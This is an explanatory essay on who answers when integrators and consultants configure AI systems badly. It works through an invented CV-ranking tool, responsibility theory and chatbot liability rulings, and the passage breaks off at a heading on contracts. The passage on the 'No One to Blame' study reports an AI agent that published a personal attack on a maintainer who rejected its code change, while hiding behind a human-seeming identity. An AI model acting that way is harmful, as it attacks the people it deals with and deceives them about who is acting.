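# Who answers when an AI system is configured badly: consultants, system integrators and prompt engineers

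## Who configures an AI system for an organisation, and what they decide

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train general-purpose AI models, which can draft letters, summarise medical notes or sort job applications. A bank or hospital that wants to use such a model has to fit it to its own work. Someone writes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before a user types anything. Someone also connects the model to the organisation's files, decides which actions it may take and arranges for staff to check its output. These choices make up the system's configuration, and they shape its behaviour without changing the trained model.

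An integrator is a person or firm that configures an AI system for an organisation, whether as an outside consultant or as a member of the organisation's own staff. Integrators work between the model developer, which trains the model, and the deployer, which uses the configured system. Most rules on AI address developers and deployers. The European Union's AI Act, for example, places its duties mainly on "providers" and "deployers", whose definitions may or may not include an integrator. When a badly configured system harms someone, it can be hard to determine what the integrator owes and to whom.

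Researchers describe the wider arrangement as an AI supply chain. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) draw it as a network in which datasets, models and products are points, and arrows show the dependencies between them. In one of their examples, a hiring tool relies on a model that predicts the quality of candidates. That model uses the output of a text-extraction tool, which in turn relies on software that reads scanned pages. They regard this specialisation as a sign of a healthy industry, but argue that it blurs responsibilities and makes liability harder to assign.

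### The firms and people who do the work

Consultancies and system integrators, firms that join separate software products into one working system, are the longest established of those who configure AI systems. They work under contract to the deployer and often advise on where to use AI before they build anything. According to Anthropic's *Building a new enterprise AI services company* (2026), such firms lead the installation of its Claude models at the world's largest enterprises, and its partners include Accenture, Deloitte and PwC.

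Software vendors also configure their own products for clients. The person they send is usually called a forward deployed engineer, which *Forward-deployed engineer* (Rijo, 2026) defines as a software engineer embedded with a customer to build the vendor's product into the customer's systems. The role comes from the data-analysis company Palantir, which until 2016 had more of these engineers than ordinary software engineers, according to *What are Forward Deployed Engineers, and why are they so in demand?* (Orosz, 2025). Larger vendors have since adopted it. Microsoft is putting $2.5 billion into a business that places 6,000 industry and engineering experts with customers. Amazon has committed $1 billion to a similar unit in its cloud division, AWS. Quartz (2026) reported that the AWS unit sends five or six engineers to each client in cycles of roughly 45 days.

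Model developers also configure systems for clients. OpenAI already had forward deployed engineers in 2025, as Orosz notes, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each launched a separate company to do this work, with outside investors. On 11 May, OpenAI (2026) announced its Deployment Company, a majority-owned firm with more than $4 billion of initial investment, and agreed to buy the consulting firm Tomoro for its roughly 150 engineers and deployment specialists. A second purchase, agreed in July, would take the number of engineers into the hundreds, according to Axios' *OpenAI deployment arm to acquire Northslope* (2026). Anthropic had announced a comparable venture with three investment firms a week before OpenAI's, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic takes shot at consulting industry in joint venture*, described it as direct competition for the largest consultancies. The venture, named Ode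 in July, is a standalone company, though its core team includes Anthropic engineers, according to Hellman & Friedman (2026), one of the investors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier Labs' FDE Armies Battle for the Enterprise*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that put the team at about 160 people and the venture at $1.5 billion. Anthropic intends Ode for mid-sized companies, such as community banks and regional health systems, that lack the staff to build these systems. Such clients will also struggle to check what the engineers have built.

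The deployer employs the remaining integrators directly. Some have the title of prompt engineer, while others are analysts or developers who also write prompts. They do not work under a services contract, and their managers can direct their work day by day.

How these groups divide the work is uncertain. Anthropic's *How enterprises are building AI agents in 2026* (2025) drew on a survey of over 500 technical leaders about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report* found that 47% of organisations combined ready-made agents with custom parts, 21% used only ready-made ones and 20% built their own. These categories don't show whether employees or hired engineers made the custom parts. A survey for the software firm Southworks, covered by IT Brief New Zealand, asked about sourcing directly. It found that 68.6% of respondents planned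 to obtain agents through IT or consulting firms and 70.9% through platform vendors, with some planning to use both, while 31.5% meant to build mainly in-house. Both sponsors sell to this market, and the Southworks figures cover plans, not actual sourcing. Hiring also suggests demand for outside help, however. Rijo reports that postings for forward deployed engineers on the job site Indeed rose by more than 800% in nine months of 2025, and Nazarova (2026), in *Forward deployed engineers*, counts over 7,300 US postings in the first nine months of 2026.

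Public records do little to fill the gap. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) used more than 13,000 public documents to map a network of about 9,700 organisations. They acknowledge that private deals are missing and that coverage is densest around the large model providers where their search began. Such a map will usually miss links like a consultancy's contract with a mid-sized employer.

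The kinds of integrator also overlap. According to Greiner (2026, *IBM consultants will deploy OpenAI services*), IBM's consulting services will include engineers trained by OpenAI, and the consultancies Capgemini and McKinsey are investors in OpenAI's Deployment Company. Neely (2026, *Forward-deployed engineers expose the services core of AI (McKinsey)*) reports that McKinsey itself admits the line between an embedded engineer and a traditional consultant is still blurry. A job title is therefore weak evidence of what a person decided. Some embedded engineers decide a great deal. For example, AWS advertised on the job board AbilityLinks for someone to "own the technical strategy" of a customer's AI programme and make its architecture decisions.

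### A project from start to finish

A typical OpenAI engagement starts by identifying where AI could create the most value. The engineers and the client's leadership then choose a few workflows, and the engineers design, build and test a system that connects the models to the client's data, tools and controls. Practice varies between projects, but the decisions are commonly divided as follows.

| Step | Decision | Who usually takes it | Usual record |
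|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the model | Which model and version, from which supplier | Integrator recommends, deployer approves | Contract, invoices, model name in the settings |
| Writing the system prompt | What the model should do, favour and avoid | Integrator, after talking to the deployer's staff | Current text; earlier versions if someone kept them |
| Connecting data | Which files and databases the model can read | Deployer's IT staff grant access; integrator selects and arranges the content | Access approvals, database settings |
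| Granting tools and permissions | Which actions the system can take, such as sending an email | Integrator proposes, deployer's security staff approve | Permission settings, activity logs |
| Setting thresholds | Which score leads to which treatment | Deployer's managers, often at the integrator's suggestion | A number in a settings file |
| Designing human review | Who checks, what they see, what they can change | Integrator and deployer together | Written procedure, log of approvals |
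| Testing | Which cases to try, what counts as a pass | Integrator runs the tests, deployer accepts the result | Test report, signed acceptance |
| Handover | What the deployer's staff receive and learn | Integrator, within the contract | Manuals, diagrams, training material |
| Later changes | Whether to alter the prompt, the data or the model | Deployer's staff, a retained integrator or the model developer | Separate logs in separate organisations |

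An invented case shows how the steps work on one another. An employer receives far more job applications than its recruiters can read, and hires a consultancy to build a tool that ranks CVs. The consultant recommends a general-purpose model and the employer agrees. (Had the employer gone to OpenAI's engineers, the choice of firm would largely have settled the choice of model. Microsoft, by contrast, advertises a choice among several developers' models for each task.)

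The employer's managers say they want reliable people who will stay. The consultant adds a line to the system prompt telling the model to give higher scores to candidates with long, unbroken employment. The tool then marks down people returning from illness or parental leave, which nobody intended. The managers never read the line. It is short and in plain English, but it amounts to a hiring policy, set by a consultant doing what looked like a technical job.

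The next steps make matters worse, although each is defensible on its own. The consultant connects the tool to the applicant database, which has no field for explaining a gap, so the model often receives the dates of a gap without the reason for it. The tool is allowed to store scores but not to send rejections, a precaution that doesn't help a candidate whose application no recruiter opens. The head of recruitment sets the shortlist at twenty names per vacancy because the team can read about that many. Recruiters see a short summary of each shortlisted candidate and can remove names before they approve the shortlist, but they don't see the system prompt or the candidates who ranked lower.

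Outside engineers can shape how an organisation detects errors in its AI tool as much as they shape the prompt. Zhao Ying (2026), writing in Chinese for the news site Wallstreetcn, relays a Wall Street Journal account of a credit-risk tool at the Spanish bank BBVA. The bank's team had worked on the tool for months before an OpenAI engineer proposed a new design that included AI agents to review the output of other agents. Accuracy rose from below 60% to 80%. The account comes from a manager at the bank, which is a founding partner of OpenAI's Deployment Company, and Zhao does not report how the bank measured accuracy.

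Before the employer accepts the CV-ranking tool, the consultant compares its rankings with the recruiters' past choices and finds close agreement. The tool does well on this test if it repeats whatever the recruiters did. It would have been more useful to test the tool on pairs of CVs that differed only in a year's absence from work, but neither side thought to ask for this.

What the consultancy leaves behind when it finishes depends on the contract. Amazon promises its clients operating manuals, architecture documents, trained staff and a versioned map of the client's data. It says the client's engineers start by observing and end up running the system alone, and presents this as a safeguard against losing knowledge when people move on. But its list does not include past versions of the system prompt or the reasons for a threshold, and after a 45-day cycle the engineers who remember those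 reasons may be with another client. OpenAI's engagements last longer, from months to years, according to Zhao.

Changes continue after handover, and some come from outside the organisation. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues point out that a developer's update to a model can break the products built on it or alter their behaviour, and that downstream firms may be unable to reverse the effect. To reconstruct a single ranking a year later, an investigator may need the developer's release notes, the consultancy's project files and the employer's settings. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, observe that contributors to AI supply chains often document little about what they depend on or who depends on them. Even complete files would mostly show what the settings were and when they changed, and the consultant may be the only person who remembers the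 reason for the line about unbroken employment.

### Four senses of responsibility

People who ask who was responsible for the rejected applicants may have any of four things in mind.

Causal responsibility means having contributed to the outcome. Here many people share it. The consultant wrote the line, the managers wanted what it was meant to do, the head of recruitment set the cut-off, the recruiters approved the lists and the developer supplied the model. Such contributions can be hard to separate. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues compare a model adapted from other components to a blended soup, whose ingredients nobody can pick out afterwards. The effect of a system prompt is easier to isolate, because anyone who still has the text, the CVs and the same version of the model can delete the line, run the ranking again and see who moves up.

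A person who contributed to a harm is normally morally to blame only if they knew of the danger, or should have known, and had a fair chance to act differently. The developer contributed to every ranking but did not know about the line on employment gaps. The recruiters could have objected, but they saw little to object to. The consultant has the weakest excuse, since anyone drafting a rule about gaps in employment might be expected to ask why people have them. The managers could reply that they hired a specialist to deal with such questions, and the consultant could reply that the employer knew its own applicants and its duties towards them.

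Accountability is the obligation to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. People who did nothing wrong can still be accountable, and their explanation may clear them. In the example, the applicant will turn to the employer, which approved the shortlists but cannot explain why the tool ranked people as it did. The consultant can explain the ranking, but has dealt only with the employer and may never hear of the complaint. An accountability gap exists when someone shaped a harmful outcome and no working rule makes them answer for their part.

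Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and it does not always follow blame. An employer may have to pay for an employee's mistake that no manager could have prevented, and a person who behaved badly may owe nothing because no legal rule covers the case.

An injured person may also want something other than money. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues distinguish four responses to harm in an AI supply chain: recourse stops the harm, repair corrects it, reparation compensates for it and prevention keeps it from happening. For a parent whom the tool ranked too low, recourse would mean removing the line, and repair would mean reconsidering the application while the vacancy is still open. The employer can reopen the application by itself, but it can't remove the line until it knows the line exists, and it may need the consultant, whose contract has ended, to find that out.

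## The view that responsibility disappears among many contributors

Everyone who worked on the CV-ranking tool can give a reasonable account of their own part, yet some applicants were never fairly considered. On one view, nobody can properly answer for a harm like this, because too many people each contributed a little to it. Philosophers and political theorists call this the problem of many hands. They first discussed it in relation to governments, and later writers applied it to software and then to AI supply chains.

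### Thompson's tests for public officials

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that it is difficult to hold any one official morally responsible for the result of a modern state's decisions because so many officials contribute to them. People usually respond by blaming whoever is at the top of the hierarchy or the group as a whole. Thompson thought that both responses distort the idea of responsibility.

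A leader who "takes responsibility" typically suffers few consequences, as Thompson (2014) noted in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, and the search for others who were responsible often stops there. If the employer's chief executive apologised for the CV-ranking tool, the inquiry might end before anyone learned who wrote the line about unbroken employment. Blaming the whole group instead allows no degrees of responsibility, so a recruiter who had objected to the tool would be blamed as much as the consultant who wrote the line. Thompson does not object to fining organisations or making them pay compensation, but he does object to holding only organisations responsible.

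Thompson's alternative is to test each person's responsibility separately. *Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) restates the two conditions: the person's act or omission was a cause of the outcome, and the person did not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

An act is normally a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. This test fails when someone else would have done the same thing, which is common in organisations because people are replaceable. The consultant might say that any other consultant would have written a similar line. Thompson replies that each replacement could offer the same excuse, and then nobody would be responsible. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other act been sufficient to produce the outcome.

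Ignorance is an excuse only when it is neither deliberate nor negligent. Executives who did not foresee a subordinate's particular mistake are not excused if they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. By the same test, the consultant is not excused by never having thought about parental leave. Compulsion rarely excuses much either. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that they had no say in which options they were given. A consultant on a fixed fee may have had no time for a proper test, but could still have told the client that nobody had done one.

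Thompson also recommends describing the outcome narrowly. Perhaps nobody caused "the environmental harm" of an oil spill, but particular people skipped the usual safety precautions on the well. Similarly, it is not obvious who caused "unfair hiring", but someone wrote the untested instruction to reward unbroken employment.

Consultants may also offer the excuse that they only advise. Wikisum's *Thompson*, a set of unsigned student notes on the 1980 article, records the reply that an adviser does not automatically escape responsibility because someone else made the final decision, and that much depends on the adviser's influence. The person who archived the notes does not vouch for their accuracy, but the point fits Thompson's general approach. This reasoning would count against the consultant here, since the managers approved a tool whose instructions they had never read.

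Thompson named the problem largely to show that people use it too readily as an excuse. He concedes, though, that after investigators have blamed every individual as far as is fair, the harm may still be far larger than the sum of their faults. For this remainder, he proposes making named people responsible in advance for watching how an organisation's parts fit together, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they fail. These overseers need independence and inside knowledge, which he admits conflict. The conflict would be sharp in an AI project, where the people who know the system best are often those the client is paying to build it.

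Thompson (2004) argues in *The Problem of Many Hands* that one official can be more responsible than another without owing a correspondingly larger share of compensation, so deciding who is responsible does not settle who pays.

### Nissenbaum's barriers to accountability in computing

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum raised this problem for computing in a 1996 essay, *Accountability in a Computerized Society*. Nissenbaum worried that computers would cause more and more harms for which nobody took responsibility, sometimes out of genuine puzzlement and sometimes to avoid blame. The essay named four barriers to accountability, which Nissenbaum and three co-authors later reconsidered for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). The last column of the table below applies each barrier to the CV-ranking tool.

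| Barrier | How it weakens accountability | In the CV-ranking example |
|---|---|---|
| Many hands | It hides who caused the harm | The consultant, the managers and the database staff each point to another's choice |
| "Bugs" | People treat a faulty act as an unavoidable error | The consultant says that every model misjudges some candidates |
| The computer as scapegoat | People blame a machine, which cannot bear moral blame | The recruiter says that the AI ranked the candidate too low |
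| Ownership without liability | Firms keep their rights in software but disclaim the harm it does | The supplier's terms exclude responsibility for hiring decisions |

The problem of many hands can arise at four levels at once. First, a company may have no single person responsible for all the development decisions. Second, different groups write different parts of the system, often adding outside software. Third, the finished system depends on other systems, which may be unreliable or fit together badly. Fourth, hardware can fail, and investigators may struggle to tell a hardware fault from a software fault. Hardware matters little for a tool that ranks CVs, but the other three levels apply. Several of the consultancy's staff may have worked on the prompt, the model came from another company, and the tool depended on the employer's applicant database.

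Machine learning makes the problem worse, according to Cooper and colleagues, because developers now reuse whole trained models as well as pieces of code. A company designs a model for many purposes, and someone else applies it to one. If the company was vague about the intended use, it may deserve part of the blame for a bad result. Many people also contribute to the model itself, so the same problem arises within each component.

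The excuse that "bugs" are to blame has also become more plausible. If a system for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94%, its developers can describe any missed cancer as one of the errors they predicted. But this defence doesn't work well for an instruction to favour unbroken employment, because a model that marks down a parent returning from leave is following that instruction.

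Cooper and colleagues nonetheless do not say that responsibility disappears. They call tracing harms through reused models "an addressable technical challenge". Following the political scientist Mark Bovens, they treat accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a regulator or a court. The actor need not be at fault, so a society may choose someone who has money, holds a senior position or can explain what happened. On this account, a rule can name the accountable person in advance, even though having many contributors makes it harder to identify the right person after harm occurs.

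### How far along the chain each actor can see

When Nissenbaum wrote, a vendor typically assembled software components into one product. Today a business application often sends data to services that other companies continue to run and change. Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that this arrangement adds an "accountability horizon", a point beyond which an actor cannot see. A company generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but may know nothing of the connections beyond them.

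Many proposals, including the EU's AI Act, rely on someone to assess and manage risks in advance, but the horizon undermines this remedy. To assess risks well, someone needs to know how the model was made, which customers usually don't know, and how people will use it, which developers usually don't know. Cobbe and colleagues therefore conclude that in many cases no actor knows or controls enough to assess the risks reliably.

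Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, describe a similar split and give three reasons why an organisation may not learn of the risks its suppliers have created. Suppliers may keep what they know to themselves, probably for commercial reasons. They may not realise that they have created a risk. Or the risk may arise only when several components meet. The line about employment and the missing database field combined in this last way. (Microsoft funded the research, and the authors would keep the organisation using the AI as the primary responsible party, while asking regulators to recognise how developers and integrators shape the risk.)

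The horizon argument is strongest for the companies at the two ends of a chain and weaker for the integrator between them. The consultant who set up the CV-ranking tool read the developer's documentation, spoke to the recruiters and handled the database, so they could probably see more of the relevant facts during the project than anyone else. Reed and colleagues caution that firms that adapt models are often smaller and less technically capable than the developers. That may excuse a small consultancy for missing a hidden weakness in the model, but not for failing to consider the effect of its own prompt.

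The deployer is in a worse position. In *Unpacking Trust Dynamics in the LLM Supply Chain*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2025) interviewed 71 people who provide, deploy or buy systems based on large language models. They found that organisations sometimes rely on one another without real trust, and that people may rely on others too much or too little when they lack bargaining power or knowledge of the supply chain. A community bank that cannot check its integrator's work is in this situation, as is the rejected applicant, who may not know that an integrator exists.

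Poor record-keeping adds to the problem because each contributor can then plausibly blame the others. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues call the result a "nobody's fault" environment.

### Which harms engineers regard as theirs

Even people who can see a possible harm may not think it is their job to prevent it. For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022; journal version 2023) interviewed 27 people who build AI systems. The interviewees included machine learning engineers, research scientists, project managers and system integrators from eight companies, three universities and six open-source projects on four continents. In interviews that mostly lasted about an hour, Widder and Nafus asked open-ended questions about responsibility for possible harms, then looked for themes in the transcripts.

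The interviewees consistently acknowledged that AI could do harm, but almost always assigned the job of dealing with it to others in the chain. One engineer had built a machine-translation demo from existing components. He did not take full responsibility for the framework because others had written it, and he did not think it was his job to correct biased translations because others would build the final product. He said "the final responsibility lies at the client's side". Another interviewee, who led a technical team making virtual-reality software for defence clients, was glad that programme managers stood between him and the users.

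Widder and Nafus trace this attitude to modularity, the practice of dividing software into parts that people can work on without knowing the details of the rest. Modularity makes large projects manageable, but it also encourages engineers to treat other people's work, and eventually other people, as outside their concern. Ambitions to grow had a similar effect. One participant worked closely with a customer to build a system on site but could not find out what the customer did with it after the prototype, because following up with every client "does not scale". Embedded engineers who move from client to client would face the same difficulty.

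The study also contains evidence against a complete gap in responsibility. Interviewees believed they had more control over a system's effects when it had fewer possible uses. An integrator fits the system to one organisation and one task, so by the engineers' reasoning the integrator has more control than most. Some interviewees acted on what they saw. A client had asked one engineer's team to track garment workers by video. The engineer noticed that the workers' days ran from six in the morning to nine at night, and the team gave the project low priority until the client withdrew. Nearly half the interviewees also mentioned privacy laws or similar requirements, which had given them a vocabulary and procedures for dealing with at least privacy harms.

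The researchers interviewed 27 volunteers, some of whom they found through existing contacts, so the sample is not a reliable guide to how common these attitudes are. The interviews also took place before businesses began to configure chat models on a large scale. They help explain how competent and well-meaning people can leave a harm unexamined, but they do not establish that those people were right about where their responsibility ended. By Thompson's tests, several were probably wrong.

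### The claim that accountability can be impossible

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, put the case more strongly than any earlier writers. They argue that in some arrangements of people, systems and institutions, nobody can fill the role of the accountable party, and that no amount of effort will change this while the arrangement lasts. They call this constitutive unaccountability.

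Nguyen and colleagues drew the framework's nine categories, divided into 20 themes, from 15 academic papers and interviews with 27 technical, legal and other AI professionals. Several themes closely describe an integrator's work. Outsourcing can spread responsibility across organisations, and responsibility can erode over time as developers hand systems over. A person can also hold formal responsibility without the authority to intervene, as the recruiters might if they signed off a shortlist but could not change the tool. One interviewee, a machine learning engineer, compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier, and imagined the excuse as "I am just using someone else's component."

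The researchers turned each theme into a question and asked those questions about OpenClaw, open-source software for running AI agents. One OpenClaw agent had proposed a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on the maintainer. The agent used an identity that seemed human, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it. The researchers found 17 of their 20 conditions in the case, using the software's documentation, the maintainer's account and an independent security analysis.

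The case shows that the questions identify real obstacles, including some that a discussion of many hands alone would miss, but it cannot show that accountability was impossible. Nguyen and colleagues apply the questions to a single dramatic incident, with no comparison case in which someone did answer for the harm, so it is unclear what a count of 17 means. A system might meet most of the conditions and still have an owner whom a court could hold to account. Their definition also allows for accountability to become possible once the arrangement changes. A consultancy has a name, a contract and a bank account, so the necessary change may be small. The deployer could, for instance, record who wrote each instruction and tell complainants that an outside firm was involved.

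### Machines that learn and the responsibility gap

Writers on AI often confuse the problem of many hands with a separate argument, made by the philosopher Andreas Matthias in 2004, that machines which learn from experience create a "responsibility gap". In his view, people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. When learning changes a machine's behaviour, its makers and operators may be unable to do either, and it would be unfair to blame them for the result.

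Either problem can occur without the other. Matthias's gap could arise with a single inventor, since it depends on unpredictability and not on the number of people involved. The problem of many hands can arise without a learning machine. If the consultant had given the employer a spreadsheet that deducted ten points for every year out of work, the same people would have contributed to the same harm through predictable arithmetic.

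In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), Daniel Tigard rejects Matthias's conclusion. He argues that moral responsibility is a flexible practice that people can extend to new technologies without finding a gap. A later handbook chapter, *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), also denies that autonomous AI causes a responsibility gap. Other philosophers go further and find many responsible people where Matthias found none.

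Tigard's reply works well against the claim that technology by itself puts harm beyond anyone's responsibility, because people regularly answer for things they could not predict in detail, such as the behaviour of a dog or a new employee. It works less well against the problem of many hands. Even when the practice of holding people responsible is flexible, someone has to find out who did what, and the rejected applicant may have no means of doing so. Responsibility can also be fragmented, and showing that everyone involved bears some of it does not solve that problem. The consultant may answer for the instruction, the head of recruitment for the cut-off and the database staff for the missing field, while nobody answers for the way these choices combined.

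### Whether firms divide work to avoid blame

Responsibility may disappear among many contributors by accident, because the work is complex, but some writers suspect that firms find this useful. In a summary of the interview study for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, David Gray Widder recalls that OpenAI disavowed accountability for the pay and conditions of workers who filtered traumatic material for ChatGPT, because it had outsourced the work to a subcontractor. Widder compares this with Nike, which at first disavowed the sweatshops where subcontractors made its shoes.

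Cobbe and colleagues offer more systematic evidence about large cloud providers. In their standard contracts, these companies reserve the right to change or withdraw a service and disclaim legal accountability for the results of its use. The contracts also typically describe the companies as data "processors", which under European law handle personal data only on a customer's instructions and so have lighter duties. They do this even when the companies use the data for their own purposes and probably have the fuller duties of a "controller". European judges look at the facts as well as the contract, but only if someone brings a case.

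This is good evidence that providers write contracts to limit their responsibility, but weaker evidence that they divide the work for that purpose. Programmers have split large systems into modules since the 1970s to cope with complexity, and an employer may hire a consultancy simply because it has no one who can build the tool. Widder and Nafus report that the translation engineer seemed to be stating what he believed to be a fact rather than making an excuse. Dividing the work also carries risks for the firms. Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues note that problems that began elsewhere in the chain can damage an organisation's reputation.

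Showing that a firm divided its work to escape blame would require evidence such as internal advice recommending the split for that reason, or the choice of a costlier arrangement with no other advantage. Interviews with engineers are unlikely to provide this evidence, because engineers seldom decide how their employers structure deals. The suspicion therefore seems justified for disclaimers but unproven for outsourcing itself. A firm's motive would affect how harshly to judge it, but the applicant faces the same obstacles either way.

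### Where the integrator's instructions survive

Most of these arguments were developed about program code, training data and models that are hard to interpret. A system prompt is different because it is usually written in ordinary language. Suppose the consultancy kept every version of the CV-ranking prompt, with dates and the names of the people who changed it.

In that case the claim that nobody can trace the cause is much weaker. An investigator with the same model and CVs can rerun the ranking twice, once without the line and once with the line restored and the reasons for each gap added. If each change on its own moves the returning parents up the list, both the line and the missing field were causes by Thompson's test. Neither the consultant nor the database staff could then escape responsibility by blaming the other, although the database staff may have a better plea of ignorance.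 Blaming "bugs" or using the computer as a scapegoat fails for a similar reason, since the text shows that a person asked for the behaviour.

Matthias's argument still has some force when the instruction is vague. If the consultant had written only that the model should prefer "reliable" candidates, the model might have treated career gaps as a sign of unreliability without being told to. The prompt would then look harmless and would not explain the ranking. Even so, a consultant who knows that models respond to vague words in unexpected ways has a reason to test them. The fault would then be the failure to test, which is harder to trace than a bad instruction.

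The horizon argument still applies in a different form. Only someone who has the instructions can read them, and the applicant doesn't have them. The people closest to the harm may be blamed whatever the file contains. The file may also be out of date, because suppliers can alter a system after its designers have finished, as happened with Tessa, an eating-disorders charity's chatbot. Keeping old versions solves this only if everyone who can change the system contributes to the same record.

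Good records don't make the owner of a piece of work liable for it. A complete file could prove that a named consultant wrote a careless line and that the line kept a particular applicant from getting an interview, yet the consultancy still might not owe that applicant an explanation or compensation. That depends on what the consultancy promised the employer and what legal duties it has to people with whom it has no contract.

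## The view that the deployer should answer and recover its losses by contract

One way to spare the rejected applicants a search through many contributors is to make the deployer answer for all of them. On this view, the applicants claim against the employer, which then recovers what it can from the consultancy under their contract. The applicants don't need to find out who wrote the line about unbroken employment. The employer and the consultancy should be able to settle that more easily, because they worked on the tool together and signed an agreement about it.

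The argument is partly about convenience, because applicants know who turned them down but may never have heard of the consultancy. It is also about fairness, because the employer chose to rank CVs with AI and saves its recruiters' time by doing so. If it could keep that saving while applicants suffered from the errors, it would have little reason to choose its tools carefully.

In *AI and Liability*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2026) bases a similar argument on the law of agency, under which a company answers for what its representatives do on its behalf. A company that hires people to write summaries is liable for inaccuracies in those summaries, and a contract that a human agent signs in its name binds it. Schneier wants the law to treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, a firm that replaced its writers, lawyers or doctors with AI would save on wages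 and also escape liability for mistakes.

The comparison has limits. As Reed and colleagues point out, legal responsibility for a human agent or a faulty machine is not absolute, and depends on which risks were foreseeable and what precautions someone took. A company that pays for a human agent's mistake may also have a claim against the agent. It can't claim against software, so its claim has to be against the people who built or configured the software.

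### Companies that blamed the chatbot

Companies have tried several times in court to avoid responsibility for their AI systems, and the best-known attempts have failed. An early example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page of the website ruled out applications after travel, and the airline refused a refund.

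Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity, a phrase that Schneier and others have attributed to the airline. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. It awarded Moffatt, who had no lawyer, C$812.02, including interest and fees.

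Moffatt v. Air Canada shows how much it helps a victim with a small claim to have a single party to sue. Air Canada told the tribunal nothing about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision doesn't show whether a supplier or the airline's own staff had configured it. Moffatt won without having to find out. Because that information is missing, the decision also doesn't show whether the airline could have recovered the money from anyone.

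Aesthetify, a German company that offers cosmetic treatments, tried to shift responsibility to its consultant. The company is run by two doctors who appear in public as Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick. In April 2025 its website chatbot falsely stated that both were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then gave them two specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued, and has published the Higher Regional Court of Hamm's May 2026 judgment.

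Aesthetify said that an outside consultancy had developed, configured and trained the chatbot using only the company's own web pages and frequently asked questions. Nobody disputed that this material was accurate. The association did not concede the rest of the account, but the court found against the company even on its own account. It regarded the chatbot as a technical means of talking to patients, over which the company had enough control. As evidence of that control, the court cited the changes Aesthetify promptly had made after the association complained: a prompt instruction to answer neutrally when a question contained the German word for a specialist doctor, and a filter to block that word in replies. The court reasoned that the company could have made this easy fix before launch, since patients considering cosmetic surgery were bound to ask about qualifications.

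The judges also relied on a rule in German unfair-competition law that makes a business answer for infringements by those it engages. The danger of a false answer should have been obvious to Aesthetify or its contractor, and a failure by the contractor counted against Aesthetify. The contractor was not a party to the case and did not have to explain its work to the court. Aesthetify's position was very close to the employer's in the CV-ranking example.

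The court ordered Aesthetify to stop making the claims or face a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable breach, and to pay €260 towards the association's warning letter. The rule on contractors covers orders to stop or undo an infringement, not compensation, and the court allowed a further appeal. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) nevertheless treats the case, together with the Canadian one, as a sign that judges will apply ordinary liability standards to chatbots.

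### Google as both developer and deployer

On 28 May, the Munich Regional Court I (2026) ruled against Google over its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above ordinary search results. Two related publishing companies complained that the summaries accused them of subscription traps and linked them to businesses they had no connection with. None of the pages Google cited connected them to those businesses. The court granted most of the preliminary injunction the publishers wanted and awarded no damages.

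German courts normally hold a search engine liable for other people's content only after someone has notified it of an obvious infringement. They reason that people could not use the internet without search engines and that a search company cannot investigate every site it lists. The Munich judges found that neither reason applied to Google's AI summaries, because people can search without them and Google can compare a summary with its sources. They also rejected Google's argument that users know they should check what AI tells them, since a false statement can do harm even if a reader could disprove it.

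The court also considered what would happen if Google did not have to answer. The publishers could not sue the owners of the cited websites, who had never made the false statement, so in many cases nobody would have to correct it. This is the ruling's strongest support for the view that the deployer should answer, because the court treated the lack of anyone else to sue as a reason to hold Google directly liable.

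The ruling is less helpful for deciding between a deployer and its integrator. The court held Google responsible because it had introduced the AI, offered it to users and had sole influence over the algorithms. The employer in the CV-ranking example also introduced its tool, but it shared control with a consultancy and depended on a developer for the model. The Hamm decision fits that arrangement better because it accepts control exercised through a contractor. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, nonetheless reads the two rulings, along with others from Frankfurt and Hamburg, as converging on the principle that a company is responsible for the output of a generative system it puts between itself and the public.

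That may prove right, but the Munich and Hamm rulings can both be appealed, and Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International. All these cases concern false statements. Ranking CVs involves no statement to the public, so a rejected applicant would have to rely on other law.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, has limited the responsibility of companies further up the chain. It set aside its earlier order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could produce fake consumer reviews. According to Holland & Knight (2026), the FTC noted that its complaint had not alleged that Rytr wrote deceptive material itself, or knew or had reason to know that its customers would use the tool unlawfully. The same reasoning would protect the developer of a general-purpose model, but it would give less protection to an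 integrator, because an integrator configures a system for one client and usually knows what the client will do with it.

### How a contract passes the loss back

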